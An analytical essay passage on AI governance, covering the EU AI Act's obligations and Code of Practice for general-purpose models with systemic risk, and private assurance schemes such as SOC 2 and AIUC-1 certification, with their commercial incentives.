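The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the models. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, with an extra two years for models already on the market by then. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026.

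Few of those standardised methods existed when the law passed, so the EU lets developers use the Code of Practice to show that they comply until formal European standards are available. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must find another adequate way to show compliance. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

The Code generally requires outside evaluators as well as the developer's own tests. A developer is exempt if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched for qualified evaluators and could not find any. The second exemption is realistic because qualified evaluators are scarce, but it could also reward a developer for searching badly. The Code limits this risk by requiring an early public call for applicants.

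The EU differs most from the American arrangements in how it can respond when a developer's own answer is poor. The developer still defines its risk tiers, but the Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, and ultimately order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. The Commission need not accept the developer's interpretation, just as it did not have to accept Stripchat's method of counting users under the Digital Services Act. If the Commission publishes its reasons, its decisions could gradually make the open-ended parts of the law more precise, as court rulings do.

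It may take as long to do this as it took to reach its preliminary finding on scam advertisements at Meta. Developers may release several generations of models in the meantime, so the reasoning in a decision about one model's safeguards would need to be general enough to help with later models.

### Standards for sale

Private organisations have not waited for governments. The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) have announced a joint offering for companies that want to show their AI agents are safe to use. One part is SOC 2, in which an accountant tests a company's controls over matters such as security and privacy against criteria the AICPA publishes. The other is certification under AIUC-1, AIUC's own standard for AI agents, which includes technical tests repeated every quarter.

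Quarterly retesting is better than an annual report for a product that changes every few weeks. Pairing accountants with technical specialists also makes sense, because accountants know how to test controls and the specialists know how to attack an agent. The AICPA's own criteria are still out of date, but a notice for a KPMG webcast describes forthcoming changes that will cover new technologies such as AI.

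Nearly everyone who recommends these products also sells something connected with them. Desai, who calls the joint offering promising, runs Schellman, which provides this kind of assessment. AIUC sells certification, auditing and insurance, according to a notice from Schellman. In August, KPMG (2026) announced that it was the first Big Four firm to have an AI product certified under AIUC-1, after more than 900 technical tests. The number of tests doesn't indicate how difficult they were. Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance* reports the accounting profession's view that it is ideally placed to do this work.

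AIUC's insurance business could improve its incentives as a certifier. A certifier that only charges fees earns more by passing more products. If it must also pay when a certified product causes harm, it has a reason to make its tests predict that harm. This works only if AIUC bears the losses itself, and only for harms common enough to appear in insurance claims, such as an agent leaking a customer's data. Catastrophes that kill thousands of people would be too rare for insurers to use past claims to improve the tests, and probably too expensive for any insurer to cover.

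AIUC-1 therefore doesn't fill the gap in developers' safety frameworks. The tests KPMG mentions cover problems such as invented answers and hidden instructions that hijack an agent. These problems matter to a business buying an AI product, but testing for them would not establish whether a developer had "sufficiently minimized" the risk of severe harm.

Private standards could still influence the law. SB 813 directs California's agency to align its criteria with existing professional standards where practicable, and to accept audits prepared for substantially similar requirements. Mondaq expects this to save money for companies that already have reports such as SOC 2, although they would first have to check for gaps. This sensibly avoids duplicate work, but if the agency checks for those gaps carelessly, criteria written to reassure software buyers could determine what California accepts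 as evidence of AI safety.
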